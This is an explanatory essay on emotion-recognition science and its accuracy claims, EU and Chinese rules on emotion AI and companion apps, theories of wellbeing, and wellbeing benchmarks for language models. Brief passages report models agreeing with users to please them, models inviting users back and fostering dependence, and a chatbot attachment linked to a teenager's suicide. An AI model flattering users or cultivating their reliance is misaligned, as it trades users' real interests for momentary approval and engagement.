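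Each camp would then commit in advance to a statistical model. The basic emotion model would have one core pattern for anger, plus adjustments for intensity, manners and self-control. The constructionist model would have a separate pattern for each combination of situation and goal, and these patterns would not need to share any features. Both teams would fit their models to half of the participants and try to predict the other half. Testing on new people would remove an unfair advantage for the constructionists, since a model with more patterns will always fit the data it has already seen. If the core pattern predicted the new people better, especially when they were alone and had no reason to hide anything, the result would count strongly against Barrett's theory. If the situational patterns predicted better, and people in the same situation resembled each other whether or not they were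 angry, it would be hard to justify keeping the core pattern.

The hardest part would be deciding which episodes to count as anger. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* argues that the theory of constructed emotion gives priority to what people report, because no outward sign can identify the emotion. A follower of Panksepp would object that an animal can be enraged without reporting anything, and that people often deny being angry. The two teams could run the whole analysis twice, once using participants' own reports and once using situations classified in advance. If the same model performed better both times, the losing team would find it hard to blame the choice of criterion.

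## What do emotion-recognition systems measure, and how does the law treat them?

Most developers of emotion-recognition systems hire observers to say which emotion a face, voice or sentence expresses, then train software to predict the observers' answers. They don't ask people what they felt or classify situations from outside, as researchers who study anger can. The software may detect anger if anger has signs that outsiders can read, but otherwise it detects only what observers tend to call anger. European and Chinese regulators have written rules for these systems while it remains unresolved whether anger has such signs.

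### From a face to a label

The developer of an emotion-recognition system has to start with a list of emotion labels. Campolo, in *Labels and Emotions*, traces the usual list to Paul Ekman's experiments. For a study published in 1969, Ekman's team went through 3,000 photographs of posed faces and kept those that seemed to show a single emotion. They then asked people in several countries to match each face to one of six labels. Campolo argues that this design suited machine learning unusually well, because a program can learn from labelled pictures and then do the matching in place of a person.

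Any labeling scheme suits some theories better than others. Asking raters to choose one of six emotions for each face suits basic emotion theory. Ratings of pleasantness and arousal fit the constructionists' idea of core affect. An appraisal theorist would want raters to mark whether something had blocked the person's goal and who was to blame. GoEmotions, a set of 58,009 Reddit comments, uses 27 emotion labels. Alan Cowen, who helped develop semantic space theory, co-wrote the GoEmotions paper.

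The developer must also decide who labels the emotions. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 earlier collections of emotional text, which used between 4 and 27 categories. Outside observers labelled 13 of them. The other was a survey in which people described their own experiences of seven emotions that the researchers had chosen in advance. Relying on observers makes sense if emotions have recognizable outward signs. But if Lisa Feldman Barrett is right that people make anger out of bodily sensations, concepts and context, an observer who sees only a face or a sentence lacks most of the evidence.

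Some developers ask raters to label facial muscle movements instead of emotions. In the late 1970s, Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks facial movement into 44 units. Coders record which units moved and don't have to judge what the person felt. Ekman estimated in 1992 that coding one minute of film took an hour and that coders needed about 100 hours of training. Emotion researchers and computer scientists met that year to discuss using neural networks to do the coding.

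A list of muscle movements does not favour any of the theories. But a product that reports emotions has to interpret the movements, usually with a dictionary that matches them to emotions. For a forerunner of the coding system, Ekman's team compiled the dictionary from their own observations and intuitions, which they checked with a mirror and by looking at each other.

Raters often disagree, so developers usually take a majority vote. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) gives an example in which two of five raters label a text "confused", two label it "disappointed" and one labels it "neutral". A developer who wants a single label must break the tie or discard the text. Either choice treats disagreement as noise around one right answer, which is reasonable if emotions are distinct kinds and some raters have missed the signs. Semantic space theorists would object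 that the writer may feel something between confusion and disappointment. Developers can instead train models on the disagreement, but a system that reports one emotion per clip usually discards that information.

Training then teaches the model to predict the winning label from any feature that helps. If loudness predicts the label "angry", the model will use it. Campolo describes a habit among machine-learning researchers of treating a model's success as evidence that its labels match something real beneath the data. This inference is weak, because the call-centre software that had learned to flag shouting would also pass its test.

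Finally, the developer reports an accuracy figure. To calculate it, the developer sets aside some of the labelled clips, runs the model on them and counts how often its answers match the observers' labels. Because the test treats those labels as correct, it cannot reveal a mistake that the observers share.

### What "90% accurate" means

Suppose a company has its model and a panel of observers label the emotion in 100 recorded calls, and asks each caller what they felt. The model's label matches the observers' on 90 calls, and the observers' label matches the caller's report on 60. Given only these two figures, the model's label could match the caller's report on anywhere from 50 to 70 calls.

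The model departs from the observers on only 10 calls, so its score against the callers can differ from theirs by at most 10. In the worst case, all 10 departures fall on calls that the observers labelled as the callers did. The model loses those 10 matches and ends up with 50. In the best case, all 10 fall on calls where the observers and the callers disagreed, and each time the model gives the caller's answer. It then gains 10 matches and reaches 70. In general:

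observers' match − model's departures ≤ model's match with own reports ≤ observers' match + model's departures

With these figures, the limits are 50% (60 − 10) and 70% (60 + 10). If there are only two labels, and the model's departures from the observers' labels are unrelated to the observers' mismatches, the expected figure is 58%, because the model keeps 54 of the observers' 60 matches and gains 4 of the 40 calls they missed. But the departures may well cluster, for example because both the model and the observers probably find quiet callers hard.

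"90% accurate" therefore correctly describes the model's agreement with observers but is misleading about how well it identifies callers' emotions. If the company had sorted calls into "angry" and "not angry" and the callers split evenly between the two, a coin toss would match their reports half the time, which is the bottom of the model's range.

Training the model to agree more closely with the observers doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting what callers say they felt. A model that agreed with the observers on every call would match the callers' reports on exactly 60% of calls. If the model had matched 70% before, this training would lower that figure to 60% while raising its advertised accuracy from 90% to 100%. To find out where in the range a model falls, the company has to collect callers' own reports and compare them with the model's answers.

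Callers' own reports are also an imperfect standard. Some callers will deny being angry, and a basic emotion theorist might trust a racing heart and a raised voice over the denial. The company has to decide whether to predict what observers perceive, what callers report, or a bodily state that both may miss.

### Emotion tests for language models

The same problem affects tests of whether language models understand emotion. To avoid relying on observers, Shu and colleagues collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which the writers named their own feelings in phrases such as "I feel panicked". They blanked out the emotion word and asked 14 language models to fill the gap. The writers had used 251 different emotion words.

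The models seldom produced the exact word, although some came close to its general meaning. They included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The design also makes low scores likely. For example, in a post by someone with no acting experience who had landed a film role, the missing word was "afraid", and "nervous" would have counted as wrong.

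To give partial credit, Shu and colleagues broke each word down into psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight basic emotions, plus positive and negative sentiment. The writers could describe their feelings in any words they liked, but the scoring mapped those words onto a fixed set of basic emotions. A constructionist would accept the data but dispute that mapping.

In *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, a paper with funding from the AI company Inflection AI, Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) argue that many existing tests lack a sound account of what emotion is. They point out that a test's format can commit it to a theory of emotion. If people construct emotions in context, a short story without its cultural setting may test the wrong thing. If signs of emotion are spread across face, voice and timing, a text-only test measures skill with language. They want test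 designers to involve experts, use multi-turn conversations, report how far raters agreed, and publish a separate score for each ability.

Some of these proposals would help whichever theory is correct, but others add a further dispute. Parks and colleagues want tests to reward responses that support people and to fail unsafe ones automatically. A swindler would therefore count as less emotionally intelligent than a kind person who reads people equally well. That may be a sensible standard for a product, but it combines a factual question about perceiving emotions with a value judgement about how to treat people. Separate scores would show buyers whether a model had failed to perceive emotions or to treat people well.

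A 2026 study by Inoshita and three colleagues found that language models can reproduce the most common emotion label without reproducing the spread of human answers. For example, a model might answer "confused", as the largest group of raters did, but not reflect that almost as many chose "disappointed".

### Does a product need a theory of emotion?

Developers can answer much of this criticism by saying that their software predicts how people will perceive an expression, and that this is useful whatever emotions turn out to be. This is a good reply, because a developer can predict that most listeners will call a certain recording angry without having a theory of anger, and can check the prediction by playing the recording to more listeners.

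The defence works fully when the customer wants to know how people will perceive something. An animation studio may want to know whether audiences will think a character looks frightened, and a company may want to know whether its automated voice agent sounds impatient. In both cases the target is the observers' judgement, so 90% agreement with observers is 90% accuracy. The software could also help a human agent who sounds irritable without feeling it, because callers will react to how the agent sounds.

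Even then, the developer has to say whose perception the model predicts. American and Hadza adults described the same posed faces very differently, so a model trained on American answers would predict Hadza answers badly, though neither group was wrong about its own perceptions. The list of permitted answers also affects how people label faces, as it did in the forced-choice experiments.

Problems arise when a product displays "customer angry" instead of "most of our raters would call this voice angry". One way to check a product is to replace the shorter wording with the longer and see whether the intended use still makes sense. Sending callers who sound angry to experienced staff passes this check, since a mistake does little harm and the staff can listen for themselves. Cutting an agent's bonus because callers sounded angry fails it. A caller who is hard of hearing and talks loudly would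 count against the agent, even if the model had correctly predicted how the caller would sound to others. A search for customers who felt badly treated would also fail, because it would miss those who were furious but polite.

Even if the scores predict something valuable, such as which customers will cancel, the company still has no evidence that they measure anger. It could drop the emotion label and train a model directly on past cancellations.

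Averages are easier to defend than individual readings. If a company changes its phone menu and the share of calls that sound angry falls by a third, callers are probably less annoyed, provided that the change did not affect who called or how long they spoke. But Inoshita points out that many products act on one person at a time, such as a car that changes the sound in the cabin when it classifies the driver as frustrated. A wrong guess is harmless if it only changes the sound, but the same software could also report the driver's frustration to an employer, who might act on it.

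### Who decides what an emotion means?

R. S. Kim proposed in 2026 that when a system's reading conflicts with what the person says, the person should remain the final judge, a principle Kim called "affective sovereignty". Kim defended it on ethical grounds, while Inoshita tries to derive it from the limits of measurement.

Inoshita defines the meaning of an emotional expression as the distribution of labels that a population of annotators would give it under fixed instructions. Part of the uncertainty about that distribution comes from having too few annotators, and disappears as more join. The rest is disagreement that would remain with any number of annotators. If half the population would say "confused" and half "disappointed", for example, more labelling will not produce a single correct answer.

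Small panels also make expressions look less ambiguous than they are. A simple measure of ambiguity is the chance that two randomly chosen annotators would disagree. For an even split between two labels the true figure is 0.5. An estimate that plugs in the proportions from *n* annotators will on average give

0.5 × (1 − 1/n)

The average is 0.40 with five annotators and 0.495 with 100. Inoshita concludes that a machine's confident label is not evidence that it has resolved the ambiguity, because it may just have reduced divided judgments to one word.

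The argument also needs a value premise, and Inoshita states it openly. Nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative about a quantity the system cannot in principle recover. Since machines cannot recover the ambiguous part of an emotion's meaning, Inoshita gives authority over it to the person concerned, who knows most about the context and may come to misunderstand themselves if outsiders keep supplying wrong labels.

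The statistical half of the argument is sound, but it supports the conclusion less well than Inoshita suggests. Enough annotators could estimate the distribution to any desired precision, so the main obstacle is cost. But they cannot make a divided population agree, and neither can the person concerned. That person may know that he or she felt disappointed, but this is a fact about the person, not about how strangers would label the text. In the argument, "meaning" first refers to the annotators' verdict and later to the emotion's significance to the person who has it.

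The practical reasons are stronger. People usually do know more than a camera about why they are upset, and a mistaken label can harm them. Inoshita claims that people should have the last word on how to interpret their feelings, not that they are infallible about them. A product could respect this without a settled theory of emotion by showing its uncertainty, declining to label ambiguous cases, and letting users correct or reject a reading. But this authority need not extend to how others respond. If a caller shouts threats and insists that he isn't angry, the agent may still reasonably end the call.

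### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The rule, Article 5(1)(f), was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025). The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No authority had announced any enforcement by early 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, published *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, its overview of the bans.

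Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion-recognition systems as a reason for restricting them. It says that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. It lists the main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These closely resemble the criteria in the 2019 review by Barrett and her colleagues, which the Commission cites in a footnote to its guidance.

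Doubts about the science cannot be the whole reason for the ban, because they don't explain where it applies. Companies may still analyse customers, whose faces are no easier to read than employees'. The ban also exempts medical uses, although the science is no better for them. The recital's other reasons fit the ban's scope better: these systems intrude on people's privacy, and workers and students are in a weak position to refuse. If researchers found a reliable vocal sign of anger, the scientific objection would disappear, but the privacy objection would become stronger because employers could read their staff accurately.

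The ban covers inferring emotions, which the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish from detecting expressions. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its presenters smile at the camera, because detecting a smile is not emotion recognition. It would become emotion recognition if the software concluded from a smile that a presenter was happy. Detecting a raised voice is likewise allowed, unless the system uses it to infer anger.

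Critics of emotion recognition have been urging this distinction on developers, and it gives companies a reason to describe what their software observes. An employer can still work around it, because a manager who sees a list of the employees who raised their voices most often will conclude that they were angry. Developers probably cannot rely on the perceived-expression defence, though. The European Commission says that companies may not escape the ban by referring to attitudes, and that the ban covers a system that finds somebody is "showing" an angry attitude. A label such as "sounds angry to most listeners" looks very similar.

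A law can ban a system that labels an employee "angry" without relying on a correct theory of emotion, but it still has to decide which states count as emotions, and scientists dispute that. Recital 18 of the EU AI Act gives 11 examples, including happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and disgust, which are five of Ekman's original six. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so an employer may monitor drivers for tiredness. Constructionists think that an unpleasant, drained feeling is part of what the brain turns into an emotion, and that whether a state is physical or emotional therefore depends on how the person interprets it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis of the ban, adds that neither the Act nor the guidelines separate emotions from moods, and that signs of pain or fatigue can look like signs of emotion.

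The Commission also reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as facial images, voice or typing rhythm. Article 5(1)(f) does not contain this limit. The Commission takes it from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system" to keep the two provisions consistent. On this reading, the ban does not cover software that infers emotions from written text alone.

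| Use in a call centre | Position under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Inferring agents' anger from their voices | Banned |
| Doing so only for an agent's own training | Allowed if the results cannot affect the agent's position |
| Inferring customers' anger from their voices | Not banned, but high-risk |
| Inferring agents' mood from the text of their emails | Outside the ban |
| Monitoring agents for burnout | Banned, despite the medical exception |

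The limit to biometric data does not follow from the scientific doubts either. Michael and colleagues' tests on patient calls give no reason to trust text more than voice. Models reading transcripts missed nearly all the frustrated one-word answers, while a model working from the audio could catch more of them, but only with many false alarms.

The rules in the table also leave a gap that would worry the union representative who objected to linking bonuses to anger scores. Because the software analyses customers' emotions, Article 5(1)(f) does not appear to forbid it, even if the company uses the results to set its agents' pay. Such a system would still count as high-risk, both because it recognizes emotions and because it evaluates workers. Data-protection law may also prohibit it. In 2022 the Hungarian data-protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken several principles of data-protection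 law by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in voices.

High-risk systems will have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and accuracy. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and other uses on the same list, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their developers significantly change the design. The amendment did not change the ban on emotion inference at work and in education, which is already in force.

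### China's duty to respond

China requires some companies to notice when a user is in distress, rather than stopping them from reading emotions. The rules cover "human-like interaction services", such as AI companions and virtual partners, and came into force on 15 July 2026. Officials worried that users might become dependent on these products. Chinese policy discussions had also often cited the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot character, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026).

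The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies in April 2026. Singer and Sheehan describe the draft, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes the final measures.

| | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
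| Services covered | Those that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and engage in "emotional interaction" | The same, but the emotional interaction must be "ongoing" |
| Extreme emotions | Assess users' emotions, and take "necessary measures to intervene" | Produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| Danger to life | A human takes over the conversation if the user clearly raises self-harm | Intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact |
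| Dependence | Assess users' dependence, remind them that they are talking to an AI and suggest breaks | Show similar reminders when there are signs of dependence, including one after every two hours of continuous use |

The word "ongoing" narrows the rules considerably. The draft could have covered nearly all chatbots, because almost any chatbot will discuss feelings if a user brings them up. The final text expressly excludes customer service, work assistants, education and question-answering where there is no ongoing emotional interaction. A call centre's voice agent would therefore normally be exempt, even if callers were angry.

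The change in the response to self-harm is also sensible. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. Latham & Watkins mention no human takeover in their summary of the final text. But contacting a relative could also make matters worse if the relative is part of the problem.

According to Latham & Watkins, the final measures set out how providers should respond when a user shows extreme emotions, so providers still need some way of detecting emotion. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reported that the rules require platforms to detect emotional distress. A Chinese companion app must therefore detect its users' emotions, which a European employer may not do to its staff by analysing their voices.

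The Chinese duty assumes that extreme emotion shows in what users say or do, which is a weaker assumption than the one behind a system that sorts faces into anger, fear and disgust. The provider needs to recognize severe distress but doesn't have to identify the exact emotion. Basic emotion theorists and constructionists disagree much less about whether people can tell pleasant states from unpleasant ones than about specific emotions. Users also often state the most important facts, for example by writing that they want to die. The duty's weakness is that the measures leave providers to decide how much distress counts as "extreme".

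That decision affects many people who aren't in severe distress, because such distress is rare at any given moment. Suppose an app has a million users in a day and 1,000 of them are in extreme distress. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% will be right. Showing a kind message to 9,990 people who don't need it does little damage, but telephoning their families would do a lot. The final measures reserve calls to families for threats such as suicide, and a provider could reasonably require stronger evidence before making one.

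Dependence is harder to define than distress. The two-hour reminder is easy to apply but only a proxy for it. A user who spends three hours writing a comic novel with a chatbot will see the reminder, but someone who has dropped all other friends and talks to a virtual partner for 90 minutes every night will not, unless the provider has another way of spotting dependence. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese university's social-science journal on regulating these services, argue that the measures need better definitions and propose combining a general definition of the services with a list of examples. They also propose considering users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection.

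Chinese regulators often leave such details to technical standards. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the relevant standards committee, responded to the draft with a test for "emotional interaction" that avoids defining emotion. A system would need to meet any two of three criteria: it actively recognizes emotions, the results change what it says, and it uses a structured empathetic style. The test is easier to apply than a psychological definition because an inspector can examine the software without deciding what the user feels. But it could discourage precautions. An ordinary chatbot that began to detect distress and adjust its answers to help would meet two of the criteria and become subject to rules that would not apply if it did neither.

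## How do developers measure wellbeing when its theories conflict?

China's rules on companion apps are meant to prevent dependence, presumably because it is bad for the user. Whether a heavy user is worse off depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers have long disagreed about that. Psychologists have built questionnaires around several of their theories. AI developers have borrowed from these theories and questionnaires, but mostly to grade what models say rather than to measure users' wellbeing.

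Consider a retired man who lives alone and talks to a chatbot for four hours every evening. He enjoys these conversations more than anything else in his day. He has also stopped meeting the two friends he used to see every week, and says he doesn't miss them.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for a person in itself, not just as a means to something else. In *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, Fumagalli (2022) describes the usual division of theories into three families, which goes back to Derek Parfit's 1984 work.

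Hedonism, the best-known theory in the mental-state family, holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. On this view, the chatbot is good for the man if the pleasure it adds to his evenings outweighs any suffering it causes later, and it doesn't matter that he isn't talking to a person.

Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. The man wants to keep talking, so the chatbot is good for him in that respect. But a desire must actually be fulfilled, and believing that it has been isn't enough. If he wants somebody to care about him and the chatbot doesn't, that desire is unfulfilled however content he feels. Many versions also discount desires that arise from ignorance or compulsion, so whether the chatbot is good for him overall depends on what he wants and which of his desires count.

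Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Friendship is on most lists. The man has lost two friends, so he is worse off in that respect even if he never misses them.

A hedonist could therefore recommend the chatbot and a list theorist could advise against it, although they agree on every fact about his evenings. Each theory also has a familiar weakness. Hedonism implies that a happily deceived person is doing well. Desire theories imply that people benefit from getting what they want, but people often want things that do them no good. List theorists have to explain how friendship can benefit a man who doesn't care about it.

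### What the questionnaires ask

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), Alexandrova finds three conceptions of wellbeing in psychology, each with its own instruments. The conceptions resemble the philosophers' theories but don't match them exactly.

Hedonic psychologists ask people to rate their feelings at intervals through the day. Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger proposed summarizing these ratings as a "U-index", the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. If someone used to spend 6 of their 16 waking hours miserable and now spends 2, their U-index has fallen from 38% to 13%.

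Other psychologists ask people to judge their lives as a whole. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, asks people how far they agree with five general statements, such as that their life is close to their ideal. Because people apply their own standards, this is probably the psychological scale closest to desire theories. But it measures whether the man thinks he has what he wants, which may differ from whether he has it. Economists more often infer what people want from what they choose or pay for. By that measure, a man who chooses the chatbot every evening is doing well. A company that treats hours of use as proof of its app's value makes much the same assumption.

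A third group of psychologists measures flourishing, or good functioning in several parts of life. The PERMA model, for example, covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard, uses six domains: happiness (including life satisfaction), physical and mental health, a sense of purpose, good character, relationships, and financial security. According to *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026), he treats the first five as ends in themselves and the last as a means of sustaining them.

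The questionnaires rely on what people report about themselves, even though they look like objective lists. VanderWeele asks people whether they are content with their relationships and whether those relationships are as satisfying as they would want. A strict list theorist would want to know whether the lonely man has any friends, but the man could honestly give high marks either because he is content without any or because he counts the chatbot as one.

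| Theory | What is good for a person | Nearest instruments | The lonely man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasant experience | Mood ratings through the day | Better off |
| Desire satisfaction | Getting what one wants | Choices, or the Satisfaction with Life Scale | Better off by his choices, but perhaps not by his own view of his life |
| Objective list | Goods such as friendship and health | PERMA, VanderWeele's domains | Worse off as regards friendship, though the questionnaires may miss it |

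### Mixed claims

Suppose a company runs a flawless trial and announces that its companion app improves wellbeing. A user's old friends could accept all the data and still reject that claim, because they might disagree with the company's definition of wellbeing.

Alexandrova calls such a finding a "mixed claim", meaning an empirical hypothesis about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "The app makes people spend longer online" is an ordinary empirical claim. "The app improves wellbeing" is mixed, because someone had to decide what counts as doing well before measuring it. This decision also limits what researchers can discover. In Alexandrova's examples, life-satisfaction surveys cannot show that a constant complainer is doing well, and hedonic measures cannot show that a tortured artist is doing well.

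Alexandrova rejects the idea, which she derives from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, that scientists could avoid the value judgement by reporting only conditional findings, such as "If wellbeing is a good balance of feelings, the app improves it." Somebody would still have to decide which conditionals were worth testing, since the world's traditions offer many more theories than researchers could test, including wellbeing as knowledge of God. Scientists also couldn't leave the decision to philosophers, because value judgements recur throughout a study and researchers often learn about values from facts. For example, developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to children's wellbeing partly because they knew how institutions affected orphans.

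These are good reasons for scientists to keep making mixed claims, but the conditional wording would still improve most company announcements. If readers know that a company measured "wellbeing" with mood ratings, they can at least decide whether the result matters to them.

Alexandrova worries that researchers may impose a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may fail to notice that they have made a value judgement at all. To guard against both, she proposes that researchers bring to light the value judgements in their methods and measures, check whether those judgements are "invariant to disagreements", and consult the relevant parties. The company behind the companion app would state that its result rests on mood ratings, look for judgements that all sides could accept, such as that severe distress is bad for people, and consult users and perhaps their families.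 On this account, a science of wellbeing is objective if its values have been through a fair public process. In a shorter piece, *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova writes that the "public justifiability" of these judgements makes the field trustworthy.

Fumagalli objects to Alexandrova's wider approach, in which philosophers and scientists adjust theories and findings to each other until they fit. Many combinations of theory and evidence fit together but support different definitions of wellbeing, and Fumagalli argues that supporters of the approach have given no informative criteria for choosing among these combinations. The three rules face a similar difficulty, because the lonely man, his daughter and a psychiatrist are all relevant parties and may still disagree after the company consults them.

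Alexandrova can reply that the rules are meant to give a community reasons to trust a study's values, not to identify the one true theory. This is a fair answer for a study of one town, but it is less helpful to a company that has to set one default for users in many countries, most of whom it never consulted.

### Benchmarks that grade the answers

The Flourishing AI Benchmark is an early attempt to score language models on wellbeing. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues built it for the technology company Gloo and describe the process in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025). They took VanderWeele's six domains and added a seventh, faith and spirituality.

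VanderWeele had regarded religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues added it partly because the Barna Group, which researches faith and culture, had found that people with ties to an active church tend to flourish. But that finding would make faith a cause of flourishing, which is no reason to include it in the definition. Their better reason is that communion with God is central to what many religious people mean by flourishing. That justifies including faith in a definition for those people, but the benchmark applies the same standard to advice for everyone.

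The benchmark has 1,229 questions. About 69% have fixed answers and come from sources such as medical tests and a collection of moral scenarios. The rest ask for advice. Judge models, including GPT-4o mini, play experts in each dimension and mark the advice against 25 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it is actionable. Each dimension gets one score for correct answers, one for advice on its own questions, and one for advice on other questions that happens to touch on it. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of these three, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions:

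overall score = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d₇)^(1/7)

A geometric mean penalizes a low score in any one dimension more than an ordinary average would. Of the 28 models tested, OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, short of the target of 90. It scored 43 on faith and between 66 and 88 on the other dimensions. Without faith, a disputed part of the definition, its overall score would have been 78. That six-point difference is larger than o3's four-point lead over the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but o3 would still have come first, since Gemini would have scored about 74 without faith.

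Ignorance of religion doesn't explain that low score, because the model answered 74% of the factual questions about it correctly. But its advice scored 43 on questions of faith, and 25 on other subjects where a judge considered the advice relevant to faith.

Hilliard and colleagues graded answers without measuring any user's wellbeing, so the grades depend on the judges' ideas about what helps people. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how good those ideas were. It tested GPT-4o mini and three other models on survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models' predictions of a person's life satisfaction were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression. The models gave too little weight to how free people felt, and were less accurate in poorer countries. These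 models are now old, and judging advice is a different task from predicting survey answers, but the result is a reason to check a model judge against real people before relying on it.

The newer and much larger *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) draws 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Each metric is a behaviour that a model should show or avoid. One model plays a teenager or an adult for up to six turns, and another judges whether the tested model showed the behaviour. Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful ones 53.1% of the time. The simulated users deliberately pushed for failures, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

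The team draws on several theories, including VanderWeele's and self-determination theory, which says that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships. It doesn't choose between them because it considers a definitive list of human outcomes unattainable. But the individual metrics still favor some theories over others. Under one metric, a model fails if it invites the user to come back, and models avoided doing this in only 1.7% of conversations. A hedonist would want to know whether a lonely user enjoyed coming back. The metric makes sense only if dependence is bad in itself or leads to something bad.

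Combining many metrics doesn't avoid the choice of theory either, because the metrics need weights. In the main results, every conversation counts equally, so the sources that supplied the most metrics have the most influence. Three of the 26 sources supplied 377 of the 809 metrics, while the benchmark on emotional dependence supplied 15. When the team gave each benchmark equal weight instead, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second at avoiding harmful behaviour, and GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second to fourth.

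Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they measured proxies. Passing a test of supporting autonomy does not show that a model makes anyone more autonomous. They asked 19 outside experts to review a sample. On four metrics that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed between 44% and 73% of the time. Despite this disagreement, the automated judge matched the majority verdict fairly well, in 83% of cases (kappa = 0.67).

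### A proposal to train for wellbeing

In August 2026, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argued in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that developers should train models for wellbeing as well as test them on it. Developers now rely heavily on raters who choose the response they prefer from a pair. This rewards responses that please people immediately, for example by agreeing with them. The position paper calls for at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained on later outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. Users could choose a "concierge" that does as they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them, and could always overrule the model.

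Anderson and colleagues don't commit to a single philosophical theory of wellbeing. They claim only that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete and sometimes misleading guide to what is valuable, which most theorists could accept. This claim is enough to criticize current training but not to design a replacement. They suggest following up with users after days or weeks, using established questionnaires such as the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. If a user's PERMA score rose while his life satisfaction fell, developers would need a rule for deciding whether the chatbot had done well.

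The paper proposes keeping several goals separate and varying their weights with the context and the role the user has chosen. This gives the user part of the choice between theories, which is also the paper's main defence against the charge of paternalism. The approach works best for people who know what they want from the conversation. The lonely man might well choose the concierge role, and a list theorist would think he had chosen wrongly. Because the paper is a proposal, it reports no measurements of anyone's wellbeing.

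### OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance

OpenAI has already put a definition of unhealthy attachment into a widely used product. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, that covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors helped by writing ideal responses, rating models' answers or advising on the approach.

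OpenAI sets out the definition in what it calls taxonomies, detailed guides that describe sensitive conversations and good and bad responses to them. Staff use them to teach and test the model. The taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as a user who becomes attached only to the model and neglects "real-world relationships, their well-being, or obligations". This wording lists relationships separately from wellbeing, so losing friends appears to count as a harm even if the user feels fine, which is close to an objective-list view. In OpenAI's published example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks them, then says it is there to add to the good things people give them and that they deserve connection with others too.

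Many people would approve of that reply, and a hedonist might too, reasonably guessing that friends make most people happier in the long run. But the reply assumes that human company is better for this user, which is the very point the theories disagree on.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment, or 1,500 in every million. It warned that such rare cases are hard to detect and that the estimate could change materially. It reported three measures of improvement:

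| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from recent real conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | About 80% fewer responses that broke the taxonomy |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 97% of responses complied, up from 50% |
| Experts' ratings of 507 responses | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired responses |

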